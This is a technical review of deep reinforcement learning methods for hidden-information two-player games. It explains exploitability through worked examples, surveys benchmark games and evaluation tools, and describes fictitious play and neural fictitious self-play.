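# Deep reinforcement learning for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information: neural fictitious self-play, PSRO and Deep CFR compared

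## Why ordinary self-play fails when information is hidden

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned them. Deep reinforcement learning stores the result in a neural network, which can generalise to situations that never came up in training. For games, the program usually trains against a copy of itself, a method called self-play. Self-play produced AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi, where both players see the whole board. In poker, or in the board wargame Stratego, where each side hides the identity of its pieces, the same method can produce policies that a prepared opponent consistently beats.

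Researchers built three families of methods to prevent this in two-player games: neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), policy-space response oracles (PSRO) and deep counterfactual regret minimization (Deep CFR). Each adapts an older algorithm that provably finds safe policies in games small enough to solve with a table. Researchers disagree about whether these adaptations are worth the added complexity. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that simpler general-purpose methods, properly tuned, do at least as well as all three.

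### Policies, equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses, so player 1's payoff is enough to describe each outcome. The game has hidden information ("imperfect information" in the technical literature) when one player knows something the other does not, or when both move at once. Simultaneous moves count because they are equivalent to player 1 moving first and keeping the move secret until player 2 has moved.

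A player's information state is everything that player has observed and done so far. Several positions can share one information state, because the player cannot tell them apart. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*. Each of two players rolls two dice and shows one. Player 2 has a hidden 5 and a visible 6, and sees player 1's visible 4. Player 1's hidden die could have any of six values, so player 2 has to treat six possible positions alike.

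A policy gives a probability for each action in each information state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given information state. J(π₁, π₂) is the average payoff to player 1 when player 1 follows π₁ and player 2 follows π₂. A best response is a policy that earns the highest average payoff against a fixed opponent policy. A fixed opponent behaves like part of the environment, so finding a best response is a single-player problem, and reinforcement learning can approximate the solution.

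A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy also has the best worst case, so its expected payoff is at least the value of the game against any opponent (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*). A player who uses equilibrium policies and takes each seat equally often therefore cannot lose on average. This guarantee disappears with three or more players, which is one reason so much of the research is limited to two-player games.

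Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. It is half the sum of what best responses gain in the two seats:

expl(π₁, π₂) = ½ × [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

The maximum, taken over all policies π₁′ of player 1, is what a best-responding player 1 wins against π₂. The minimum, taken over all policies π₂′ of player 2, is the worst result π₁ can suffer, and its negative is what a best-responding player 2 wins. An exploitability of 0.1 means that an opponent who knows both policies and takes each seat half the time wins 0.1 per game on average. At a Nash equilibrium, exploitability is zero.

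Definitions of exploitability vary a little. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) averages each player's gain from deviating, which for two players gives the same number as the formula above. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) adds the gains without dividing, a measure called NashConv, so its figures are twice as large for the same policies. Poker researchers usually count in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. At a table with a $100 big blind, an exploitability of 50 mbb/g costs $5 a hand.

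### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest familiar game in which naive self-play fails. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If both players choose each action with probability 1/3, every action has an expected score of (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0, so neither player gains by changing strategy and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose both players always choose rock instead. A best responder plays paper and wins 1 in either seat, so exploitability is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. This is the maximum possible, since no payoff in the game exceeds 1, and by symmetry the same holds for always paper and always scissors. Learning methods that estimate a value for each action and take the highest can express only deterministic policies, as Rudolph and colleagues note, so they cannot learn a good policy for this game.

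In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock and plays the best response to its own latest policy at each iteration moves to paper, then scissors, then rock again.

| Iteration | Latest policy | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of latest | Exploitability of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | scissors | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
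| 4 | rock | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | paper | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 100 | rock | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.01 |

The learner's latest policy is still maximally exploitable after a hundred steps, even though each step improves it against its most recent opponent. But the average of its policies approaches the equilibrium.

That second fact is a coincidence of this game. Schmid warns against generalising from it and gives a counterexample with two actions, A and B, in which player 1 wins 1 if both choose A, wins 4 if both choose B, and loses 2 if they differ. At equilibrium both players choose A two times in three. When the players take turns to best-respond, player 1 switches to match player 2 and player 2 switches to avoid a match, so each plays A half the time. These averages have an exploitability of 0.75. An algorithm that relies on averaging must therefore choose its successive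 policies so that their average converges to equilibrium.

Self-play can fail even when a deterministic equilibrium exists. Schmid adds a fourth action, water, to rock-paper-scissors. Water ties with everything, so both players choosing it is a deterministic equilibrium. A learner that starts from rock never finds this equilibrium, because water earns 0 against rock while paper earns 1, and it keeps cycling through rock, paper and scissors.

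Smaller steps do not help either. Policy-gradient methods shift the probabilities slightly towards the actions with the highest current payoff, instead of jumping to a best response. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) tested a plain learner of this kind, which circled around (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) without approaching it. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version for a standard learning rule that favours the actions with the highest total payoff so far, minus a penalty that keeps play random. In sequential games with hidden information whose equilibrium gives every action some probability, nearly every run repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point.

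### A position has no fixed value

Chess and Go avoid most of this problem because the value of a position doesn't depend on the moves that led to it. Repeated best responses can still fail to converge in such games, but Schmid shows that they reach optimal play if each response is optimal in every position, including those the current opponent would never allow. This guarantee does not hold when information is hidden.

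A small bluffing game shows why ordinary self-play fails when information is hidden. Ferguson and Ferguson solve it for any stakes in *The Endgame in Poker*. In the version used here, each player puts $1 into the pot, and player 1 then draws a card that wins half the time. Only player 1 sees the card. Player 1 may check, which ends the game and gives the pot to the better hand, or bet another $1. After a bet, player 2 may fold and lose the $1 already in the pot, or call with another $1 and see who wins. Betting a winning card never earns less than checking it, so player 1 always bets with one. The remaining question is how often player 1 should bluff, that is, bet with a losing card.

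Player 2's prospects after a bet depend on the answer:

| Player 1 bluffs with a losing card | Chance that a bet is a bluff | Calling earns player 2 | Folding earns player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | −$2 | −$1 |
| one time in three | 1/4 | −$1 | −$1 |
| always | 1/2 | $0 | −$1 |

Player 2 sees the same pot and bet in all three rows, but calling is a blunder in the top row and clearly right in the bottom one. The rows differ in how player 1 would have acted earlier with a card that player 1 may not hold. At the equilibrium, player 1 bluffs one time in three, player 2 calls two bets in three, and the game is worth a third of a dollar to player 1. The two cards can't be analyzed separately. Hawrilenko makes this point about poker in general in *Game Theory for Humans*, a set of MIT lecture slides: the right play with one hand depends on the play with all the others.

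Naive self-play cycles here as it does in rock-paper-scissors. If player 1 never bluffs, player 2 learns to fold to every bet. Bluffing then always works, so player 1 learns to bluff every time, player 2 learns to call every time, and player 1 stops bluffing. Over the cycle, player 1 bluffs half the time and player 2 calls half the time, and neither is the equilibrium frequency.

The same dependence also undermines search, which programs such as AlphaZero combine with self-play in chess and Go. These programs look some moves ahead, estimate the value of each position at the end of the lookahead, and choose the move that leads to the best estimated value. Brown and colleagues show the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win or loss counts double if either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent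 who plays this way, every action has an expected value of zero, so a program that looks one move ahead gets three equal values and cannot work out the equilibrium probabilities from them.

Brown and colleagues make search work by including in each position the probabilities that an outside observer would assign to each player's hidden information. Their program, ReBeL, used this method to beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that such constructions need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces.

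### Average policy and last iterate

Training produces one policy per iteration. The last iterate is the final policy. The average policy is the mixture of all the policies, and a player uses it by picking one at random before the game and following it to the end.

Averaging the past policies' action probabilities separately at each information state generally gives the wrong result, because some of those policies rarely reach that state. Suppose one past policy reaches a certain information state whenever the cards allow and then bets, while another takes the actions leading there only one time in ten and then folds. An equal mixture of the two bets 10 times in 11 at that state, but simply averaging their probabilities there would give one time in two. The correct average weights each policy by the probability that its own earlier actions lead to the information state.

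Many classical convergence proofs cover only the average policy. Lee, Kroer and Luo (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games*, prove that counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the tabular algorithm behind Deep CFR, can fail to converge in its last iterate. The last iterate sometimes does well in practice, and they cite an earlier result on two-player limit hold'em in which the final policy of a variant, CFR+, was better than its average. Some newer proofs establish a guarantee between average-iterate and last-iterate convergence. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) distinguishes last-iterate convergence from best-iterate convergence, which means that at least one policy in the sequence comes very close to equilibrium. Best-iterate convergence is the weaker guarantee because that policy still has to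 be identified.

A tabular algorithm can average its policies by adding the current probabilities, suitably weighted, to a second table after every iteration. A neural network has no separate entry for each information state. It computes its policy from shared weights, and averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies. One option is to store every past network and draw one at random for each game, but the memory required grows with training. Another, used by Deep CFR, is to train an additional network to imitate the mixture of past policies, which requires a large store of past decisions and adds imitation error. Perolat and colleagues describe deep networks as inherently difficult to average over time. This difficulty is a large part of the appeal of regularised methods, which add a penalty that damps the cycling so that the last iterate itself converges.

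### Three classical ideas

Each of the three families is based on an earlier algorithm for small games. NFSP is based on fictitious play (1951), in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past policies. PSRO is based on double oracle (2003), in which each player keeps a growing set of policies and repeatedly adds a response to the best mixture of the opponent's set. Deep CFR is based on counterfactual regret minimization (2007), which minimises regret separately at each information state. The regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the policy actually played, summed over past iterations.

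## The benchmark games and how strength is measured

The proofs for fictitious play, double oracle and CFR cover policies stored in tables. The evidence for the neural versions is experimental, so it depends on which games researchers choose and how they score the results.

### The games

The table groups the usual test games by size. The middle group consists of the five games that Rudolph and colleagues prepared to compare algorithms.

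| Game | How it is played | Information states |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | | |
| Kuhn poker | Three cards, one to each player, and a single bet of fixed size | 12 |
| Leduc hold'em | Six cards in three ranks. Each player gets one card, and a shared card appears after the first of two betting rounds. A pair beats a high card | 936 |
| Liar's Dice, one six-sided die each | Players roll in secret and take turns raising a bid on how many dice show a given face, until one calls "liar" | 24,576 |
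| **Middle** | | |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Tic-Tac-Toe with the opponent's marks hidden. A player who tries an occupied cell learns this and picks another | 6.0 million |
| 3x3 Dark Hex | On nine hexagonal cells, one player tries to connect top to bottom and the other left to right, with the opponent's stones hidden | 6.1 million |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | As above | 15.7 million |
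| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | As above, but trying an occupied cell costs the turn | 23.3 million |
| Abrupt 3x3 Dark Hex | As above, but trying an occupied cell costs the turn | 27.3 million |
| **Large** | | |
| Flop hold'em | Texas hold'em that stops after the first three shared cards and two betting rounds | over 10⁹ |
| Heads-up limit hold'em | Two private cards each, five shared cards, four betting rounds, fixed bet sizes | over 10¹⁴ |
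| Heads-up no-limit hold'em | The same with bets of any size up to a player's whole stack | about 10¹⁶⁰ |
| Stratego | Each player sets up 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see until they fight. Capturing the flag wins | over 10³³ set-ups per player |

The Stratego figure is only the number of ways one player can arrange the pieces at the start, so it is not comparable with the others. Stratego has far more information states than that.

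In Liar's Dice, the number of information states grows quickly as dice are added. Every bid must outrank the one before it, so the set of bids made determines the bidding history. With one six-sided die each, there are 12 possible bids and therefore 2¹² histories. Multiplying by the six possible rolls gives the 24,576 information states that *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) lists. Two five-sided dice each allow 20 bids and 15 distinguishable rolls, which makes 15 × 2²⁰, or 15.7 million. Counting methods can differ between papers, so sizes need checking before they are compared. Fan and Farina put the same game at 52.4 million, which equals 25 × 2²¹, the count if a 3 and a 5 is treated as different from a 5 and a 3 and finished games are included.

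### Why results on Leduc hold'em mislead

Leduc hold'em has been the standard test in game-solving research for two decades. Rudolph and colleagues list two dozen earlier papers on deep learning for these games, and about three quarters of them report exact exploitability on Leduc. None reports exact exploitability on a game with more than 24,576 information states.

Leduc is so small that a neural network does not need to generalise. Rudolph and colleagues used training runs of 10 million steps on their five games. A run of that length would give more than 10,000 steps for every information state in Leduc, but fewer than one for every two information states in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Their networks have over half a million weights, far more than they need to memorise a strategy for Leduc's 936 information states.

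Doing well in Leduc therefore requires very precise probabilities in a few recurring situations. In a large game, the learner mostly faces situations it has never met, where it needs a reasonable policy far more than a precise one, so an algorithm can do well in Leduc and poorly in a large game.

Small games are still useful for catching mistakes. Rudolph and colleagues rewrote an existing NFSP program in a different software framework and used Leduc to confirm that both versions learned at the same rate.

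### Exact exploitability

Exploitability is the natural measure of strength because it does not depend on which opponents are available. However, computing it requires finding a best response, which means working out the expected payoff of each action against the opponent's policy. The direct way is to go through every possible course of the game, which is difficult in large games. Abrupt 3x3 Dark Hex, for example, has 29 billion positions.

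Rudolph and colleagues released a library, exp-a-spiel, that avoids the walk by using the sequence form, a compact way of writing policies that dates from the 1960s. A policy becomes a list with one number for each action at each information state. That number is the probability that the player's own choices lead to that state and then to that action, ignoring chance and the opponent. If x is player 1's list and y is the opponent's, player 1's average payoff is x·A·y. The matrix A holds, for each pair of entries, the payoff of the games that end there, multiplied by the probability of the cards or dice.

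The bluffing game from the previous section is small enough to do by hand. Player 1 has four entries: bet or check with a winning card, and bet or check with a losing one. Player 2 has two, call and fold. A winning card comes half the time, so a bet with a winning card that player 2 calls contributes $2 × ½ = $1. Multiplying A by player 2's list gives the worth of each of player 1's entries:

| Player 1's entry | Player 2 calls two bets in three | Player 2 always calls |
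|---|---|---|
| Bet a winning card | 5/6 | 1 |
| Check a winning card | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bet a losing card | −1/2 | −1 |
| Check a losing card | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Best response in total | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The best response takes the larger number for each card. Against the equilibrium policy, it earns a third of a dollar, the value of the game. Against a player who always calls, it earns half a dollar, so in the worst case always calling loses player 2 a sixth of a dollar more per game than the equilibrium policy does. In longer games, the program starts with the last decisions, picks the best action at each, and passes the values up to earlier ones. The work in this final pass grows in proportion to the number of information states.

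For these games the sequence form is about 1,000 times smaller than the full game tree. The matrix A would still need too much memory, so exp-a-spiel generates its entries during multiplication and then discards them. On the board games it divides the 81 possible pairs of opening moves among parallel threads. In Liar's Dice every bid is public and the dice are independent, so the library can compute payoffs in time proportional to the number of bidding histories.

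Rudolph and colleagues timed a best-response computation against OpenSpiel, the standard software library for research on such games, on a 24-core machine with 256 GB of memory:

| Game | OpenSpiel | exp-a-spiel |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, one six-sided die each | 5 s | 0.04 s |
| Liar's Dice, two four-sided dice each | 527 s | 0.45 s |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | out of memory | 11 s |
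| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, both versions | out of memory | 27 s |
| 3x3 Dark Hex, both versions | out of memory | 47 s |

Checking a policy takes under two minutes, so researchers can check thousands of training runs. For a neural policy, the program must first run the network on every information state to turn the policy into a list.

Fan and Farina, who use exp-a-spiel for two of their games, still describe the 3x3 board and two five-sided dice as the largest versions they can check within a reasonable budget. Tabular methods can also handle games of this size. A tabular CFR variant in exp-a-spiel brings exploitability to about 0.001 or below within 512 iterations on both versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and on abrupt Dark Hex. The five games therefore stand in for games that need deep learning, and how well results carry over to those games is a matter of judgement.

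Exploitability is also limited because it measures the size of the worst loss but not how hard that loss is to inflict. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is just as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

Papers also report strength in different units. For a uniformly random policy in Leduc, Timbers and colleagues give a score of 4.74, which is NashConv, while *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) gives 2.37. According to *StratFormer* (2026), OpenSpiel also reports NashConv.

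### 3x3 Dark Hex has a winning policy without mixing

3x3 Dark Hex, one of the five middle games, is a poor test of what makes hidden information difficult. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic policy with which the first player always wins. At each information state, the policy is a short list of cells to try in order. Under the classical rules, a failed attempt reveals an enemy stone and the player keeps the turn, so the player can try the next cell. The list has one more cell than there are unseen enemy stones, so at least one cell on it must be free.

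The policy won every game it played against a uniformly random opponent. Such an opponent makes every possible sequence of moves with some probability, so no opponent can beat the policy.

In this game, the second player loses to a perfect opponent whatever they do, so every policy for that seat is optimal and exploitability depends only on the first player's policy. A learner that never randomizes its actions can reach zero exploitability. PSRO, which did poorly on most of the other games, reached an exact equilibrium here in some runs.

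The abrupt version has no such shortcut, because a failed attempt loses the turn. The first player's advantage in that version is 0.38 per game, where a win is worth 1. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that the shortcut disappears on a 4x4 board too. They also caution that four of the benchmark's five games are closely related, all played on nine cells with hidden moves.

### Trained best responses

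For larger games, researchers approximate the best response by freezing the policy under test and training an opponent against it with reinforcement learning. This opponent can do no better than the exact best response, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. A high figure proves that the policy is weak, but a low one may only mean that the training failed.

Timbers and colleagues built an elaborate version that, before each move, samples the opponent's hidden cards from the exact probabilities implied by the opponent's policy. It then searches ahead from those samples and trains a network on the results, much as AlphaZero does. They compared it with local best response (LBR), an older poker tool that searches only a short way ahead and values the resulting positions with a simple hand-written rule. The test policies included one trained with A2C, a basic policy-gradient method.

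| Game | Policy under test | Exact NashConv | Share found by trained response | Share found by LBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | uniformly random | 4.74 | 86% | – |
| Leduc hold'em | A2C | 4.78 | 93% | – |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 97% | – |
| No-limit hold'em with four betting options | uniformly random | 8.80 | 99% | 65% |
| No-limit hold'em with four betting options | always call | 2.33 | 69% | 99% |

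The last two rows show that neither tool is always better. LBR values positions as if the opponent will call to the end, which is exactly right against a player who always calls, but it misses a third of the available winnings against the random player. Timbers and colleagues also found cases in which LBR did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet, whereas a true best response never does worse with more options. Both figures are lower bounds, so it makes sense to run both tools and keep the larger figure.

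The method needs a lot of computation. In Leduc, training the response took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact calculation, which takes 30 microseconds. The experiments on large games used 68 of Google's specialised AI processors for a day. The sampling step also requires a complete list of what the opponent might hold. This is easy to produce in hold'em but impossible in Stratego, so researchers there use ordinary reinforcement learning without the exact probabilities.

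Training an attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the policy under test. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program, then trained an attacker against versions of it from various stages. The attacker beat the version from 50,000 training steps but made no progress against versions from 100,000 steps or later. They believe it won no games early on against these later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Yet the later chess program was far from perfect, since even with search it could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine.

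### Head-to-head play

Playing two policies against each other takes little compute and works in a game of any size. In chess it gives a fair ranking. With hidden information, policy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. When this happens, the ranking depends on which policies are included.

Even a score against a perfect opponent can understate how exploitable a policy is. Timbers and colleagues played their A2C policy for Leduc against a CFR+ policy with an exploitability of about 0.00001. The CFR+ policy won 0.72 per game, but a best response would have won about 2.4, and the A2C policy was slightly more exploitable than random play. An equilibrium policy isn't designed to exploit mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

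Comparing results across papers is even harder. Rudolph and colleagues note that the field has never agreed on a common set of opponents, so two papers can both report the best results in the same game with no way to compare them.

### Matches against people and reference programs

Matches against strong humans or well-known programs are the most persuasive to outsiders, but in poker luck makes the results noisy. Fan and Farina's program played a million hands against Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018, and beat it by 33 ± 19 mbb/g. If ±19 is one standard error, as elsewhere in their paper, the result is less than two standard errors from zero. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so halving it would take four million hands. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 mbb/g and a strong professional wins about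 50.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique called AIVAT to remove part of the luck from each result. After each deal, AIVAT estimates the value of the cards dealt and subtracts the difference between that estimate and the average over all the cards that could have been dealt. It does the same for random choices by a player whose policy is known. These corrections average out to zero, so they add no bias even when the value estimates are poor. Provost and colleagues report that, in their experience, AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a match needs roughly a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

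Provost and colleagues' benchmark gives researchers access to GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium and beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. It replaces matches against humans, which they describe as costly and hard to arrange because the pay has to match what professionals could earn at high stakes and play can last for weeks.

Matches against a fixed near-equilibrium opponent still reveal only one kind of error. Provost and colleagues distinguish actions that lose money even against perfect play from sound actions taken too often or too rarely. Their program, GTO Wizard AI, does not adapt to its opponent, so it gains from the first kind of error but not the second. A player who bluffs with the right hands but twice as often as it should might lose little to GTO Wizard AI and a great deal to an opponent who adapts.

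### Benchmarks added in 2026

Three additions in 2026 target weaknesses in this set of games. All the games with an exact score are short, and random play quickly reaches most of their states. In many real games, a useful action requires a long series of correct moves. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) adds this difficulty to small games. In its "control" versions, a player who wants to play rock has to steer a marker across a grid to the rock square before time runs out. A player who fails forfeits, which scores worse than any ordinary loss. Because the marker's movements are private, a program can compute the probability that a policy ends on each square. This reduces the game to the small original plus a forfeit action, so exploitability can still be computed exactly. In the control version of a biased rock-paper-scissors, one standard method learned nothing for about 7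 million steps, although it handles the plain version well.

FootsiesGym (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) is a middle ground between card games and video games such as StarCraft II, which need enormous amounts of computation. It is built on *Footsies*, a stripped-down fighting game in which two characters move, block and attack, and a single special attack wins the round. Each action takes effect eight frames after the player chooses it, so players have to guess what the opponent is about to do. Without the delay, the trained policies only reacted to the opponent. A single workstation can simulate about 52,500 steps a second.

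Exploitability is infeasible to compute exactly in FootsiesGym, so McDonald and colleagues estimated it by training best responses with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The method from *EMAgnet* beat both versions of PPO they tested in direct matches, but the best responses earned their highest returns against it, which suggests it was the most exploitable. This evidence is weak because they tuned the methods only lightly and the gap in exploitability between EMAgnet and PPO was not statistically significant. The game is also hard to explore. One special attack requires holding the attack button for 15 consecutive steps and then releasing it with a direction. Random play does this about 0.001% of the time, and almost none of the trained policies ever used the attack.

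BluffJAX, by Reddi and colleagues, is a suite of ten hidden-information games that run on graphics processors for speed. Earlier collections for graphics processors contain mostly open-information games, and the main hidden-information collections run on ordinary processors. The ten games include five poker variants besides Leduc, and even the slowest game produces about 20 million steps a second when 10,000 copies run in parallel. The suite computes exact exploitability only for Kuhn and Leduc poker. It scores the other eight games by chips per hand or win rate, and three of those, Bluff, Werewolf and Kemps, need at least three players.

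## Neural fictitious self-play

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) is a deep-learning version of fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player responds to the average of the opponent's past policies instead of the latest one.

### Fictitious play

At iteration t, each player finds a best response to the opponent's average policy and mixes it into their own average:

new average = (1 − 1/t) × old average + (1/t) × best response

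In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock and, when two actions are equally good, keep the one they played last. After the first iteration, each player's average strategy is all rock, so the best response is paper. After the second, the average is half rock and half paper. Against that mixture paper earns 1/2, scissors 0 and rock −1/2, so both players choose paper again. They switch to scissors at iteration 5, when the average is three-quarters paper.

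| Iteration | Action played | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | paper | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | scissors | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | scissors | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 100 | scissors | 0.28, 0.36, 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | paper | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.008 |

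The players choose paper 3 times in a row, then scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on, because a longer history takes more new plays to outweigh. Exploitability after t iterations is roughly proportional to 1/√t, so running a hundred times as many iterations cuts it to about a tenth.

The average of naive self-play did even better on this game but failed on Schmid's two-action game. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average of fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions.

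Her proof guarantees only a slow rate of convergence. In a game with m actions for one player and n for the other, exploitability falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), which for ten actions each is t^(−1/18). In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the rate is always t^(−1/2), as in the table. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved this for players who may break ties in the least helpful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) then gave a game with ten actions per player in which fictitious play converges at only t^(−1/3), although no ties occur after the first move.

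Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that fictitious play can converge as slowly as t^(−1/k) for any whole number k ≥ 2. Their game for k = 4 has 20 actions per player, and reducing exploitability tenfold in it takes 10,000 times as many iterations. They designed these games to make convergence slow, and poker may not behave like them, but the result rules out a general guarantee of reasonably fast convergence.

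### Averaging over a game tree

Brown's fictitious play treats a game as a single choice by each player. A sequential game fits this form if each player chooses a complete plan, with an action for every information state, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information states. A player with 20 information states and two actions in each has about a million plans.

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, showed how to do the same calculation with one set of probabilities per information state, using the reach weighting described earlier. Let π be the old average, β the new best response, and x(s) the probability that a player's own choices lead to information state s. With a step size of α (1/t in ordinary fictitious play), the update is

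new π(s) = π(s) + w × (β(s) − π(s)), where w = α·x_β(s) / [(1 − α)·x_π(s) + α·x_β(s)]

Suppose α is 1/10 and the old average reaches a state half the time. If the new best response always reaches that state, its weight in the new average there is 0.1 / (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.18, almost twice α. If it never reaches the state, its weight is zero, so its actions there don't affect the average.

Heinrich and colleagues compared this rule on Leduc hold'em with a simpler one that uses a weight of about 1/t everywhere. Over 400,000 iterations, repeated five times, the first rule reliably came much closer to equilibrium, while the simpler one behaved erratically.

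Each iteration of the weighted version still visits every position in the game. To avoid this, Heinrich and colleagues relied on a 2006 theorem by Leslie and Collins, which shows that fictitious play still converges when the best responses and the averaging are approximate, as long as the errors vanish over time. Both steps can therefore use machine learning. In their sampled version, fictitious self-play, reinforcement learning finds the approximate best response, and the average comes from counting the player's own past actions.

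Sampling helped when the game was large. The exact method was clearly better on ordinary six-card Leduc but slower than the sampled one with 60 cards. In a game reproducing the last betting round of limit hold'em, sampled play reached an exploitability of 0.11 in 30 seconds, while the exact method was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. Both figures are the sum of the two players' gains, not the average. That game has about 10 million positions but only about 4,000 information states, and sampling concentrates on the likely ones.

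### How NFSP works

Fictitious self-play kept its counts in a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) replaced the table with two neural networks per player. The Q-network estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in information state s, and the best-response policy picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random exploration. The average-policy network, Π, is trained to imitate the player's past best responses and outputs a probability for each action.

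Training runs as follows:

1. At the start of each game, each player chooses which policy to follow until the end: the best response with probability η = 0.1, or the average policy with probability 0.9.
2. After every action, the player stores the information state, the action, the reward and the next information state in a replay buffer.
3. If the player is following the best response in this game, it also stores the information state and action in a separate reservoir buffer.
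4. At regular intervals, each network takes a few gradient steps on random batches from its own buffer.
5. Less often, the program copies the Q-network's weights into a "target" network, Q′, which stays frozen between copies.

The Q-network minimises the squared error

[ r + max Q′(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]²

averaged over the replay buffer. Here r is the reward, s′ is the next information state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The estimate for an action moves towards the reward plus the value of the best next action. The frozen copy keeps the target from shifting with every gradient step.

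The average-policy network minimises

−log Π(s, a)

averaged over the reservoir buffer. This loss is lowest when the network gives each action the share it has among the stored decisions at that information state, which takes care of the reach weighting automatically, because a past best response that reached a state more often has left more decisions there.

The buffers differ because the networks need different data. The Q-network has to learn a response to the opponent's current average strategy, so it uses a circular buffer, where new records overwrite the oldest ones, which reflect an outdated opponent. The average-policy network has to represent every past best response equally, which a reservoir buffer makes possible in fixed memory. Once the buffer is full, the Nth record is added with probability (buffer size)/N and replaces a random old one, so every record so far has the same chance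 of being in the buffer.

If the players always followed their average policies, the Q-network could still learn from the games, but there would be no best-response games to train the average policy on. The "anticipatory parameter" η supplies them by having each player use its best response in one game in ten. As a result, each player also trains against a policy slightly ahead of the opponent's average, in the direction that average is moving. Earlier work on continuous-time fictitious play had found that a suitable amount of this anticipation makes the process more stable around an equilibrium. A 2023 variant of tabular fictitious play uses a similar idea. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), it responds to the opponent's history plus the action that fictitious play would have the opponent choose next.

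### The original experiments

Heinrich and Silver tested NFSP on Leduc and on two-player limit hold'em in 2016, with these settings:

| Setting | Leduc hold'em | Limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | one of 64 units | four of 1,024, 512, 1,024 and 512 units |
| Replay buffer | 200,000 records | 600,000 records |
| Reservoir buffer | 2 million records | 30 million records |
| Target network copied every | 300 updates | 1,000 updates |

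On Leduc, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, compared with 2.37 for random play. The exact tabular method typically needs about 1,000 iterations to reach that level. Larger networks did better throughout. Heinrich and Silver then altered one component at a time. Training diverged when a sliding window of recent decisions replaced the reservoir, progress stalled when η was 0.5, and results were noisy when the reservoir favoured newer records.

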